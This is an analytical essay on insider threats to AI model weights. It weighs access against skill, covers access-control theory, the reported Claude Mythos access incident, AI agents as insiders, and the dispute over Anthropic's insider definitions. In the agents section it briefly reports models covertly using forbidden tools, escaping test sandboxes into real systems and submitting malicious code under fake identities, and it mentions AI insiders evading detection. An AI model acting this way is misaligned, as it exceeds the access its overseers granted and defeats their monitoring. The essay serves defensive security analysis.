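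AI is less reliable as a source of local knowledge. A public model can't provide information about who approves transfers at a particular company or where it keeps its unreleased models, unless someone has published that information or the user supplies it. An employee has to learn it by working there. An internal model may be different, because it can often access the company's code and systems. A new employee who can query a model with access to all the company's technical documents could learn in a day what used to take a year. The employer decides what the internal model can access, so it can limit this help in a way that it can't limit what people learn from a public chatbot.

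AI also doesn't make it easy to avoid notice. Delaney and colleagues ask developers to report whether they log all use of internal models and look for unusual patterns. An employee who asked such a model for help with a theft would risk leaving a record of the plan. Outside services keep records too, and the complaint about the recording device at OpenAI reportedly included someone's questions to a chatbot. An employee who runs a model on a private computer leaves fewer traces, but at some point still has to act inside the company's systems, where the company can watch.

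Premise 3 is therefore most convincing for technical skill, less so for local knowledge and weakest for avoiding notice. An insider already has some local knowledge from doing the job, so has less to learn than an outsider would. An unskilled employee who works close to the weights mainly lacks technical skill, which is what AI is best at supplying.

### Raising the floor or lifting everyone

Premise 4 follows from premise 3 only if AI narrows the gap between insiders. A model might help beginners a lot and experts very little. But it might help experts just as much, because they know what to ask and can spot mistakes. Skill would then still separate insiders, but at a higher level.

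Suppose that employees who try to copy a model's weights face a barrier from 0 to 10, depending on their access, and succeed if their ability is at least as high as the barrier. The storage administrator, who can already copy the files, faces a barrier of 1. A junior engineer on the team that runs the model for customers faces a barrier of 5, while a salesperson and a penetration tester with no useful permissions both face a barrier of 9.

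If AI raises the floor, everyone with an ability below 6 moves up to 6 and everyone else stays the same. If it lifts everyone, each person gains 3 points.

| Employee | Barrier | Own ability | Without AI | AI raises the floor to 6 | AI adds 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage administrator | 1 | 4 | Succeeds | Succeeds (6) | Succeeds (7) |
| Junior engineer | 5 | 3 | Fails | Succeeds (6) | Succeeds (6) |
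| Salesperson | 9 | 1 | Fails | Fails (6) | Fails (4) |
| Penetration tester | 9 | 8 | Fails | Fails (8) | Succeeds (11) |

When AI raises the minimum level of skill, access explains all the results, since the two employees with low barriers succeed and the two with high barriers fail. When AI raises everyone's skill, the salesperson and the tester have the same access, but only the tester succeeds. A company that ranked them by permissions alone would put them in the same tier and underestimate the tester, whose skill has expanded what he can reach.

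The numbers are invented, but these conclusions don't depend on their exact values. The administrator could always copy the weights, so AI doesn't change his place in the ranking. The junior engineer becomes dangerous under either assumption. AI matters most for people like him, who are close to the weights but used to lack the skill to copy them. A company that already watches its administrators might therefore need to add more of the people who work around them to its highest tiers.

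Nobody has yet shown which assumption is closer to the truth for insiders. In another context, Delaney and colleagues suggest comparing people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI on matched research tasks. A developer could use the same design for security tasks, with both beginners and experts. If the beginners caught up when using AI, skill would deserve less weight. If the experts stayed well ahead, a company would have reason to keep people like the tester in a higher tier than their permissions alone would justify.

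The second half of premise 4, that employers can't infer skill from a job title, holds up better because it doesn't require beginners to match experts. It requires only that some people in ordinary jobs can now do things their employer assumes they can't, as the junior engineer does in both versions of the example. Job titles were already a poor guide in the bank cases, where most insiders had non-technical jobs and little technical skill was needed.

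Recent cases at technology companies are less helpful here. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) discuss several insiders in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research program on hidden sabotage of AI models. They point out that insiders already have legitimate credentials and know the systems, so they can steal weights or tamper with training data without the elaborate break-in an outsider would need. Some of the insiders accused of stealing from technology companies were engineers, such as Linwei Ding, whom US prosecutors charged with taking AI trade secrets from Google. Engineers have both skill and access, so these cases have the same drawback as the sabotage study.

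Reese and colleagues are more interested in a report alleging that an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance sabotaged the training of a model by altering code. They conclude that even junior insiders could seriously threaten AI models, though they acknowledge that little information is available. But an intern who works on model training may be an excellent programmer. If the allegation is true, it counts against ranking people by seniority, but it doesn't show that an unskilled person could have done the same or that AI helped.

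Insiders could also borrow skill from other people long before they could get it from an AI model, so employers who relied on their staff's lack of skill were already at risk if those staff knew skilled people. Parker expected attackers to become more dangerous when they worked together, and the health insurance fraud is an example. In roughly three in ten cases at the information technology companies, accomplices who took part and benefited knew of the insider's plans. An AI model is cheaper than an accomplice, is available at any hour and doesn't have to be given a share of the money.

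### Whether employers know who has access

Premise 5 understates how hard access is to measure. Although an employer can change someone's permissions, unlike their talent, its records of those permissions may be incomplete and out of date.

In the sabotage cases, about 90 percent of the insiders had received administrator or other privileged access when hired, but only 43 percent had authorized access of any kind when they attacked. Most were former employees. Ranking them by their authorized access on the day of the attack would have missed more than half of them, while ranking them by the most powerful access they had ever held would have caught nearly all.

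Some of those insiders could still get in only because their employers had failed to disable their access when they left, which happened in 26 percent of the sabotage cases. In another 31 percent, the employer had disabled the insider's access but the attack happened anyway, and skill or local knowledge might have made the difference. Even in that group, employers had sometimes removed only part of the insider's access. One organization fired a system administrator and immediately closed his account, but overlooked his remote connection and didn't change an important shared password. He made the organization's system unavailable for three days. He needed to remember the password to do this, and a more skilled hacker who didn't know it might have failed.

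People who change jobs within a company can cause the same problem. Kowalski and colleagues describe a payroll employee whose employer never removed her privileged access to payroll accounts after she moved to a post that didn't require it. When an acquaintance said he was starting a financial business and needed contacts, she gave him confidential details of 1,500 colleagues. He used them for more than 100 identity thefts, which caused over $1 million in damage. Her skill had nothing to do with it, because she could get the details using her old permission.

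Such failures weaken the claim that employers know who has access, but support the claim that employers control it. The payroll company could have prevented the episode by removing a permission its employee no longer used, without judging her character or her skill with computers.

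## What counts as access

The payroll employee's old permission was still in her employer's records, where anyone who checked could have found it. Part of the fired system administrator's access came from a password he remembered, which a list of permissions would not have shown. An employer that ranks staff by access has to decide which of these kinds of access to count, and how far to trace what a person could do with each.

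### Permission, custody and knowledge

Granted access is what a person may do according to the organization's records. An employer can list it fairly easily, because its software consults the same records to decide what each account may open. Reach is everything the person could get to from that starting point, including by obtaining further permissions. Reach is enough for a thief, so an access tier should measure it as well, but an employer has to work it out rather than look it up.

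Three other kinds of access can extend a person's reach even if they have no permission to open the asset itself. One is authority over other people's access. An administrator with this authority may be able to add his own account. A manager who approves access requests has a weaker form of it, since somebody else has to carry them out.

Physical custody, meaning the ability to handle the machine that stores the asset, is another kind of access. In *We Have Met the Enemy and He Is Us*, Bishop, Engle and colleagues give the example of people who carry a printer out of a building and can then read its hard drive without any permission on the network. The paper also describes a real case from San Diego County in June 2006, when some supervisors of poll workers took electronic voting machines home before an election. Some of the machines stayed there for more than a week, where family members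 or burglars could have reached them.

The last kind of access is knowledge that a person keeps after leaving. *A Risk Management Approach to the “Insider Threat”* treats knowledge about a particular organization as a form of access. Its example is the password "gleep", which is useless to someone who doesn't know which organization's server accepts it. An employer can take back a badge and change a password, but a former employee will still remember who approves transfers and how the company names its servers.

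### Insiders by degree

Most definitions divide people into insiders and outsiders. Bishop and Gates argued in *Defining the Insider Threat* (2008) that this division is too crude and that writers don't draw the line consistently. They found that one RAND report defined an insider as an already trusted person with access to sensitive information, but elsewhere left out the requirement of trust.

Whether someone is an insider depends on the resource. If a company is worried about printed documents leaving the building, its janitor is an insider and its remote employees are not. If it is worried about files on a server, the reverse may be true. Among people who can all get to a resource, those with more rights over it are insiders to a greater degree.

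Bishop and Gates also separate two kinds of insider attack. In the first, an insider uses legitimate access for a forbidden purpose, such as passing a document to a competitor. In the second, the insider uses it to get access the organization never gave, for instance by logging in normally and then exploiting a flaw to become an administrator. Someone who already has the document open needs little skill to leak it, but finding and exploiting a flaw may take a lot. AI therefore matters much more for the second kind.

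An organization's records can't rule out either kind. Bishop and colleagues explain why by separating four layers of a security policy:

- The ideal policy takes account of people and their purposes. A doctor may read medical records to treat patients but not to sell the contents to an insurer.
- The feasible policy is what a computer can enforce. It can restrict the records to the doctor's account, but it can't tell why she is reading them or whether someone else has logged in as her.
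- The configured policy is what the administrators actually set up. It may still include an account for a doctor who left last year.
- The last layer is what is possible on the running system, including anything that a software flaw allows.

They say an insider threat exists wherever someone can do more at a lower layer than a higher layer allows. Granted access roughly matches the configured policy, and reach is closer to the last layer. An audit that only compares the settings with the official policy can find the departed doctor's account, but not the flaw or the colleague who knows her password.

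Bishop and colleagues apply this to an imaginary company that writes software for recording who owns land. Its developers work from home in Russia, Nicaragua and the United States, and connect to servers in Iowa. The company fears that somebody will secretly alter the software. Tom, a system administrator, can get to the servers and the backups. Judy, the company's president, can get to the backups but not the servers. Angie, who sweeps the machine room, can get to the servers. Kolya, a developer in Moscow, can get to the servers and his computer. His spouse, Natalya, can get to both too, because the computer is in their home.

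To build such a list, a company starts with its employees, contractors, cleaners and visitors. It then adds anyone who has access through a person already on the list, and repeats this step, possibly many times. This adds Natalya and the people who repair Kolya's computer. Bishop and colleagues concede that finding everyone would mean prying into the lives of known users and is infeasible in most realistic situations. They suggest adding stand-ins for types of people, such as one entry for whoever might send a developer malicious software.

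The list also isn't always enough to rank people by access. Tom can get to everything Judy can and more, so he clearly has greater access. But Judy and Angie can get to different things, so someone has to decide whether the backups matter more than the servers. In the example, the executives put the backups first because they contain all versions of the software. They also rank the people, with managers and administrators above developers and developers above maintenance staff. An employer that wanted to rank by access alone would drop the ranking of people, but it would still need to rank the things they can get to.

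### Whether someone could ever get a permission

Computer scientists have studied part of the problem in a precise form since the 1970s. They ask whether a particular person could ever obtain a particular permission, given everyone's current permissions and the rules for changing them.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, set out this question with an access matrix. This is a table with a row for each user or running program and a column for each thing that they might use. Each cell lists the rights that the user in that row has over the thing in that column. In one of their examples, Sam creates two files, then lets Joe run one and read the other:

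| | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Sam | own | own |
| Joe | execute | read |

The matrix records granted access at one moment, and users change it by running commands. A command checks that certain rights are present, and can then add or delete a right, or create or destroy a user or an object such as a file. In this example, the owner of a file can give anyone any right to it except ownership. Joe can't read the Code file now, but he could if Sam ran a command giving him that right.

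Harrison and colleagues call a matrix unsafe for a given right if some sequence of commands would put that right into a cell that didn't already contain it. The matrix is unsafe even if the next step deletes the right, since a program can copy a file while it briefly has permission to read it.

They proved that no procedure can answer this question correctly for every system. Their proof uses an access matrix to simulate a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time. Each cell of the tape becomes a user, who owns the user representing the next cell. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the user has over itself, and so does the machine's current state. Each move of the machine becomes a command that deletes some rights and adds others. If the machine needs more tape, the command creates another user. A particular right then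 appears in the matrix only if the machine reaches its final state. No procedure can predict for every Turing machine whether that will happen, so none can predict for every access matrix whether the right will appear.

A company therefore can't buy an auditing tool that always gives the right answer for any set of permissions and rules. It may still be able to find out who can reach its own weights. Harrison and colleagues stress that people can answer the question for individual systems, and that the result only requires designers to look at restricted cases.

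A real company also has a limited number of accounts and files, so the question can be answered in principle, but answering it may take far too long. Even if no command can create anything new, the general problem belongs to a class that probably requires time growing exponentially with the size of the matrix. Harrison and colleagues found a somewhat easier case, in which each command makes only one change, but this rules out ordinary commands such as one that creates a file and makes its creator the owner. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found a faulty assumption in the analysis of this easier case, but the general result does not depend on it.

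It is also easier to confirm that a route exists than to rule one out. Anyone can check a route by following its commands in order, but even in the easier case, Harrison and colleagues thought that some safe systems probably have no comparably short proof of safety. A company that hires testers to try to reach the weights learns less if they fail than if they succeed.

A company has to adjust the test before using it on insiders. Sam can always give Joe permission to read the file, so the answer is trivially "unsafe" if the test includes Sam. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest removing reliable users and asking what the others could still do. But a company worried about insiders needs to test those reliable users, so it has to put them back. It could, for example, assume that one administrator is hostile and everybody else is honest, then repeat the test for each of the other administrators.

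### Simpler rules and faster answers

A year after this result, *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977) gave a fast procedure for a more restricted model. Linear time means the work grows in proportion to the size of the system, so a diagram ten times as large takes about ten times as long to check.

*Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) explains the model's four rules. Users and files are points in a diagram, and arrows between them show rights. A user with a "take" right over another point can acquire any right that point has. A help-desk worker who can reset an engineer's password has a similar power, because he can log in as the engineer. A user with a "grant" right over another point can pass any of their own rights to it. Users can also create new points and give up their own rights.

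Under these rules, the direction of the arrows often doesn't matter. Suppose a manager can grant rights to an engineer but can't take any from him, and the engineer has a right that the manager wants. The manager creates a shared folder that she can take from, and grants the engineer the right to put things in it. He puts the right she wants in the folder, and she takes it out. If everyone in the diagram is a user and they all cooperate, a person can get a right whenever a chain of take and grant arrows connects them to someone who has it. Checking for such a chain is much easier than trying every sequence of commands.

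A company's rules for changing permissions determine whether it can work out who could reach the weights. If it has a few simple rules, it could recompute the list of those people every night, but if the rules are elaborate and interact, it might never be sure that the list is complete.

The basic take-grant model is too simple for most companies. A user with a grant right can pass on any right they have, and the company can't limit which ones or require a second person's approval. But *Practical Take-Grant Systems*, a doctoral thesis from Purdue University, concluded that an extended version could find security flaws in existing systems. In *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, Li and Tripunitara consider systems in which owners decide who gets access. They reject as a myth the belief that nobody can determine whether a user of such a system could eventually gain a particular right.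 For one such scheme, they give a procedure whose running time grows with the cube of the system's size. Checking a system ten times as large would take about a thousand times as long, but it would still be possible.

Snyder adds two measures that suit insiders better than a yes-or-no answer. One concerns theft, which he defines as getting a right when none of its original holders will grant it. Roughly, a user can steal a right only if they can get a take right over someone or something that already has it. The definition allows the holders to help in other ways, because a thief could trick them into it.

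The other measure is the smallest number of users who must act for someone to obtain a right. Snyder calls this conspiracy and gives a method for computing it exactly. A company could use it to separate employees who can get to the weights alone from those who need an accomplice. That would be more informative than asking whether the weights could ever get out, because with enough cooperation they nearly always could.

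All these procedures cover changes that a system's rules permit. They assume the software enforces those rules perfectly, so they leave out an employee who exploits a flaw in the software. To include such an employee, a company has to consider how hard each step is.

### Five employees and a rising floor

The company in this example and its numbers are invented. The company keeps the weights of an unreleased model in encrypted files on a computer cluster, and none of the five employees below has permission to open or copy those files.

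- The recruiter can use the hiring system and company email.
- The research engineer can run experiments on the weights through an interface that limits how much data comes out.
- The cluster administrator can't read the weights but can change other accounts' permissions, and his own.
- The executive approves requests to copy the weights to new sites, and other staff carry them out.
- The data-center technician replaces faulty parts in the machines.

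As in the earlier example, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and AI raises the floor, *f*, but each step from one kind of access to the next has its own difficulty. Someone with skill *s* can take a step of difficulty *d* if *d* ≤ max(*s*, *f*). A person's reach is everything they can get to through such steps.

| Employee | Steps to a usable copy of the weights (difficulty) | Own skill | Reach without AI | Reach with a floor of 6 | Reach with a floor of 8 |
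|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | Take over the engineer's account with a fake job application (5), then get around the output limit (7) | 1 | Hiring system and email | The engineer's account | The weights |
| Research engineer | Get around the output limit (7) | 6 | Limited use of the weights | Limited use of the weights | The weights |
| Cluster administrator | Give himself permission to read the files and their key (1) | 5 | The weights | The weights | The weights |
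| Executive | Approve a copy for a site that an accomplice controls (2) | 2 | The weights | The weights | The weights |
| Data-center technician | Remove a drive (1), then extract the key from a running machine (8) | 3 | An encrypted drive | An encrypted drive | The weights |

Nobody has permission to read the weight files, but two of the five people could get a usable copy without any AI. Both have authority over other people's access. The administrator has some technical skill but hardly uses it. The executive has almost none and needs only a colleague who believes the request is genuine. In Snyder's terms, the administrator can act alone, while the executive needs at least one other person to act, knowingly or not.

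Skill still matters at a floor of 6. If the company had a second research engineer with the same permissions and a skill of 7, she could get around the output limit and her colleague couldn't. A ranking by granted access would wrongly treat them as equals. When the floor rises to 8, it matches the hardest step at this company, so a person's own skill no longer affects their reach. Reach then depends only on the access they start with and the routes leading from it.

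At that point, however, all five can reach the weights, so a ranking by reach no longer separates the recruiter from the administrator, even though the recruiter needs two steps and has more chances to be caught. The company could restore the difference by removing a route instead of making it harder. If the engineers opened job applications only on machines with no connection to the cluster, the recruiter could not take the first step, however skilled she was. A stronger output limit, by contrast, would work only until the minimum level of skill rose high enough to get past it.

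Raising the floor can extend a person's reach but never reduce it. Between the second and third stages of the example, three employees gained access to the weights even though the company changed no permissions. An access review from January could be wrong by June because a better AI model came out in the spring. A company that uses reach to assign access tiers would therefore have to repeat the calculation when AI improves, as well as when people join, leave or change jobs.

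The model treats skill as a single number, but AI doesn't help equally with every step. It probably helps less with pulling out a drive than with writing a program that gets around an output limit. A more careful version would give each kind of step its own floor. The model also doesn't account for how difficulties can rise when defenders use AI to find and repair flaws before an employee exploits them. Reach shows only what a person could get to, not whether they would be caught or would want to try.

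### The contractor and Claude Mythos

People can have access that a company didn't mean to give them, as a reported incident from April 2026 shows. Bloomberg reported that a small group of people outside Anthropic's selected partners had been using Claude Mythos Preview. ETV Bharat's *Mythos Compromised?* (2026), which relays the Bloomberg report, dates their first access to April 7, the day Anthropic announced the limited release.

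The group belonged to a channel on Discord, an online chat service, whose members look for information about unreleased AI models. One person in the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, the group combined this person's access with a guess about the model's online location. They based the guess on Anthropic's naming formats for earlier models, which they knew from a recent data breach at Mercor, a recruitment company that handles data for AI developers. They also used ordinary online investigation tools.

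Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration, which give some support to the group's claim that it used the model. Its claim to have accessed other unreleased Anthropic models is harder to assess. Anthropic said it was investigating and, as ETV Bharat reports, had no evidence that the access went beyond the supplier's environment or affected its own systems. None of these accounts describes anyone copying the model's weights.

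The contractor's employee had legitimate access to something and so was an insider under CISA's definition, though people dispute whether a supplier's staff count, including under Anthropic's own wording. Nobody seems to have given this person permission to use Mythos, but the only remaining step was a guess, which the breach had made easier. The other members of the group had no legitimate access. They resemble Natalya in the land-records example, who could get to the servers only because of the person she lived with. None of them would have appeared on a list of Anthropic's employees.

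The Mercor breach also suggests that people can gain local knowledge of a company without having worked there. An employee would pick up Anthropic's naming habits on the job, but the group reportedly learned them from stolen data. Once such knowledge leaks, a company can't assume that an outsider has more to learn than an insider.

The case supports ranking people by reach instead of granted access, but it is weaker evidence that AI makes less skilled people more capable. The reports attribute the entry to borrowed access, leaked information and familiar tools, and none says an AI model helped. The same thing could have happened before AI models could write working attacks.

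AI might have mattered more after the group gained access. Arab 48's Arabic report *Anthropic Investigates Unauthorized Access to the "Mythos" Cyber Model* (2026) describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos became the first model to complete a simulated 32-step cyberattack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Someone with access to such a model can use it to take further steps, so access can increase skill, which in turn extends access. The group reportedly ran no hacking prompts. Tom's Hardware attributes this to a wish to avoid detection, while Arab 48 says they were interested in trying the technology. On either account, the group held back by choice, not because of Anthropic's access controls.

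### AI agents that hold credentials

Companies also give credentials to AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks with software tools. An agent that repairs code needs an account with permission to change it. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that the US government should treat agents as insider risks when they work with sensitive information. Staff at the US Department of War can already create agents with permission to use the department's most sensitive unclassified data, through a platform with more than 1.3 million users.

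Pistillo and colleagues found that most of the official definitions they examined describe an insider as a person or as personnel. They conclude that existing programs may not cover an AI model that misuses its access. An employer could close this gap by including every AI agent when it works out who can access what, even if it keeps the word "insider" for people.

An agent belongs in that calculation partly because people can act through it. If a recruiter can give instructions to a company-wide assistant that can open engineering documents, she may be able to reach those documents even though a list of her own permissions wouldn't include them. The difficulty of the step depends on how hard it is to get the assistant to show them to her. Her link to the assistant resembles a take right in Snyder's model, and one popular assistant with broad access could create such a link for every employee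 at once.

An agent can also exceed its access without being asked to. Pistillo and colleagues cite research in which models covertly used forbidden tools, though they caution that a model that does this in an adversarial test won't necessarily do it at work. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Claude models got into real systems at three organizations during tests that should have stayed in isolated environments. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in a separate test, Mythos 5 created fake identities and submitted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub. Both incidents arose from security testing, so they are weak evidence of how often an agent doing office work would behave this way, but they do show that an agent can gain more access than its operators intended to grant.

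The case for ranking by access is stronger for agents than for people. Two agents that run the same model have about the same technical skill, so if one is more dangerous, the difference comes mainly from their credentials, tools and instructions. An agent also doesn't need AI to raise its skill to the floor, because its skill comes from the model it runs on. An employer has little reason to put an agent that can change permissions on the cluster in the same tier as one that can only read the cafeteria menu.

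The insider risk from AI models differs from that posed by people, although Pistillo and colleagues call the two "functionally indistinguishable." An employer can test an agent thousands of times before giving it any credentials and can record every command it runs, which no employee would tolerate. But a company may also run thousands of copies of one agent, and a weakness in one is probably a weakness in all of them. RAND's limits on how many people may copy the weights would have little effect if each of those people could start any number of agents with the same permission.

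Monitoring may also become less reliable. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a commentary from the British defense research institute RUSI, predicts that AI insiders will be better than people at learning to avoid detection because they can take in more information and spot more patterns. However, companies can also use AI to watch AI agents. *I’m Sorry Dave* (2025) argues that AI developers and specialists in personnel security, who manage the risks from trusted staff, hardly learn from each other.

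When a company replaces an agent with a newer one, the old agent's credentials, like a former employee's, keep working until someone cancels them. An employee who knows where they are can use them, as the fired system administrator used his shared password, and the employee's actions may be recorded as those of an agent the company no longer runs.

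## Anthropic's access-based definition and the dispute over it

Anthropic has already sorted insiders by access in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary public commitments on how the company protects its models as they become more capable. Its experience is the main real test of the idea. In May 2025, Anthropic added definitions of two kinds of insider to the policy, based on the systems they can access. That November, two of its employees and an outside critic disagreed about how the definitions applied to people who work for Anthropic's cloud providers.

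### What "sophisticated" came to mean

At the time, the policy set out its protections in numbered standards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Under the ASL-3 Security Standard, Anthropic had to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal model weights. The policy's list of covered attackers included terrorist organizations, organized cybercriminals, corporate espionage teams and "internal employees", though a footnote to that last phrase limited the promise.

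In a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), Anthropic promised controls against most insider risk, excluding only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It did not define "sophisticated", which most readers would probably have taken to mean skilled. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on May 14, defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has persistent access to "systems that process model weights" or can request time-limited access to them. A basic insider has neither kind of access. Anthropic promised robust controls against basic insiders, but the standard excluded sophisticated insiders and any insider whom a state had compromised.

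The definition sorts insiders into tiers by access alone, although the tier names misleadingly suggest skill. In the earlier example, the storage administrator would be a sophisticated insider and the penetration tester a basic one.

| Insider | Version 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Employee without access to systems that process weights, acting alone | Covered | Covered |
| Employee with such access, acting alone | Apparently covered | Excluded |
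| Employee of ordinary skill whom a state has recruited | Unclear | Excluded |
| Highly skilled employee whom a state has recruited | Excluded | Excluded |

Version 2.1 was unclear about ordinary recruits because its footnote excluded only highly sophisticated recruits, while its main text already excluded state programs that target Anthropic by compromising insiders. The new definition mattered most for employees who have access and act alone. A company that used access tiers for vetting and monitoring would watch these employees most closely, but Anthropic used the tier to identify people its standard did not require it to stop.

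Anthropic left these insiders out of the standard, but in the footnote it also committed to improving its insider protections as it prepared for higher security levels. Even so, the public promise no longer included protection against the employees best placed to take the weights.

### A minor revision or a weaker promise

On its policy updates page, Anthropic (2026) calls version 2.2 "a minor revision" that amends a footnote. The policy's changelog gives the company's reasons, which depend on the two capabilities that would require ASL-3 security.

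One is the ability to help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic was mainly worried about large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, which gets past a model's refusals on almost any subject, was more likely to lead to this than theft. It added that the "relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft" did not change the risk much.

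The other capability is automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic's main concern here was that a model might sabotage the company from within, which could happen without anyone stealing the model.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected on May 23, the day after Anthropic announced its ASL-3 protections. He pointed out in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (2025) that nobody outside the company knew what share of employees the exclusion covered, and that the policy did not define "systems that process model weights". He guessed that the phrase meant any system that lets an employee work with the weights other than through a tightly restricted interface. If so, a large share of the staff might count as sophisticated insiders.

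The changelog doesn't address this criticism. It refers to employees who might be capable of theft, whereas the footnote excludes everyone with a certain kind of access. The two groups are the same only if theft requires nothing but access. If theft also takes skill, the capable group is smaller, and Anthropic was using it to justify excluding a larger one. An argument that relies on most of the excluded employees being unskilled also becomes weaker as AI models improve.

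Greenblatt also disputed the two reasons. He argued that a model stolen for its commercial value could spread to people who want weapons, and that a rival with a stolen copy could speed up its own AI research. He had some sympathy for Anthropic's position on weapons but thought the research threshold required much stronger security, partly because ASL-3 had to suffice for every model up to the next threshold. His objection about research seems stronger, because Anthropic's explanation concerns sabotage and gives no reason to think that a rival's use of a stolen model would be harmless.

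He also doubted that a company could exclude these insiders and still protect itself against organized cybercriminals, who remained on the list. Criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account, and a sophisticated insider's account would give them that person's access. Two-person approval, which Anthropic lists among its ASL-3 measures, works against both the hijacker and the account's owner, but a hardware key for logging in stops only the hijacker. So the exclusion may have weakened security less than it first appears, depending on which defenses Anthropic relied on.

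Greenblatt suspected from the timing that Anthropic's protections had met the new standard but not the old one. He acknowledged that the company might have complied throughout, for example by using temporary measures until the policy changed. Outsiders could not check whether his suspicion was right. He also thought other AI companies had made weaker security commitments.

### The cloud providers' staff

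The dispute in November concerned people whom Anthropic does not employ. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, set out his case there. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued in four steps:

1. The policy promises protection against corporate espionage teams and makes no exception for teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft.
2. Those companies offer Anthropic's models in many regions, so their data centers must hold copies of the weights.
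3. If a senior executive at one of them approved it, a team there could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
4. A competent team with that much access could extract the weights without too much difficulty.

He concluded that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy. He did not think the company had been especially reckless, and mainly wanted published commitments to mean something. He guessed that there was about a 6 percent chance that any of the three companies would consider such a theft worth the risk in the following year.

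The fourth step was the least certain. One commenter replied that being in a server room doesn't give a person access to customers' data. Amazon designed its Nitro system so that none of its staff can get to that data, and the security firm NCC Group found no gaps in the design that would undermine the claim. Habryka answered that attackers with physical access to the hardware have a long record of defeating such protections, and that Anthropic's paper on the subject recommends precautions most data centers don't yet take. Lists of who had permissions or keys to the building couldn't settle this disagreement, which was about what data a person with physical access could reach.

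Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections everywhere it deployed its models, including in the cloud, without exception. He said he couldn't discuss particular partners. Habryka asked whether this meant that no provider could extract the weights, even with an executive's approval. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered briefly that the May update excluding sophisticated insiders addressed this concern. His two answers are compatible, since a data center can meet a standard that doesn't cover such insiders. But someone who read only the first could easily have thought Anthropic was promising more.

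Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, argued that the May update put Habryka's scenario outside the policy. He doubted that cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from their partners, or that executives would approve such a theft while AI was at its current level. He also thought that people with authorized access made a natural category, because they are hard to defend against wherever they work and a company already has selfish reasons to limit their number and vet them.

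### Two readings of "access"

Habryka at first understood Karnofsky to mean that anyone who could get to the machines was a sophisticated insider, including a provider's staff and executives. He estimated that this would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and the people he had consulted had expected 50 to 100 from reading the policy. Anthropic has not confirmed either figure. RAND's three caps at SL3 add up to at most 170 people, but RAND counts people with permission to use or copy weights, while Habryka's higher figure includes people who can merely get to a machine.

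Karnofsky replied that people at Anthropic would outnumber the outsiders covered by the definition. He did not think thousands of people at its partners had authorized access to the weights. Habryka objected that this was irrelevant because the footnote refers to systems that process the weights, and a thief doesn't need authorization. Karnofsky then said he had taken "sophisticated" to mean having authorized access to the weights themselves. Even after asking around, he wasn't sure why the footnote was worded differently.

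This changed what Anthropic had promised. Two questions had become mixed together: whose staff count as insiders, and what kind of access makes an insider sophisticated. Suppose that a technician at a cloud provider can handle a machine that runs one of Anthropic's models but has no permission to read its weights. The answers to both questions determine how the policy treats him:

| Who counts as an insider | Access means getting to the machines | Access means authorized access to the weights |
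|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff and its suppliers' staff | Sophisticated insider, excluded | Basic insider, covered |
| Anthropic's staff only | Outsider, covered if he belongs to a listed group | Outsider, covered if he belongs to a listed group |

The policy excludes the technician as an insider only if both terms have their broad meaning. Once Karnofsky adopted the narrow meaning of access, Anthropic's promise covered the technician again, which reopened Habryka's original question of whether the technician could extract the weights. Karnofsky said he had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected even against partners' employees who had physical access to the machines but no authorized access to the weights. He added that the judgment wasn't his to make and that he didn't know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' security.

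If suppliers' staff count as insiders, a cloud provider executive with authorized access to the weights would be excluded under either meaning of access. Habryka doubted that many executives had such access and was surprised at the suggestion that anyone at a provider did.

The policy's wording gives each side some support. The footnote favors Habryka's reading of "access", because Anthropic refers elsewhere in the policy to "weight access minimization" and so could have written "access to model weights" if it had meant only that. The changelog's phrase about a relatively small number of employees fits Karnofsky's reading better, since it would be an odd way to describe thousands of people.

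The text supports Habryka more clearly on the meaning of "insider". The footnote is attached to the words "internal employees", and the changelog also refers to employees. Anthropic's description of the lower ASL-2 standard covers suppliers under one heading and its insider-risk program under another, "Workforce". Habryka said he had asked roughly 5 to 15 people, many with some cybersecurity background, and that nobody outside Anthropic shared Karnofsky's reading. He chose whom to ask, so this is weak evidence of what a typical reader would think.

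Karnofsky relied on CISA's definition of an insider, which includes vendors and contractors. CISA is a reasonable source, but Anthropic's policy doesn't adopt its definition. Another participant searched RAND's report, which Anthropic is supposed to follow where appropriate under its policy, and found that RAND describes insider threats at SL3 as "e.g., company employees". The "e.g." leaves room for other people, but almost every other passage on insider threats mentions only employees.

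Habryka's reading of "insider" is therefore the more natural one, but it also leaves a gap. A data center partner's technician who steals the weights alone isn't an internal employee, and he may not belong to a criminal group, an espionage team or any other group on the list. The policy requires Anthropic to document how models in a partner's data center will meet the standard, but it doesn't explicitly cover a lone thief on the partner's staff, who may be a more likely culprit than an executive with a team of spies.

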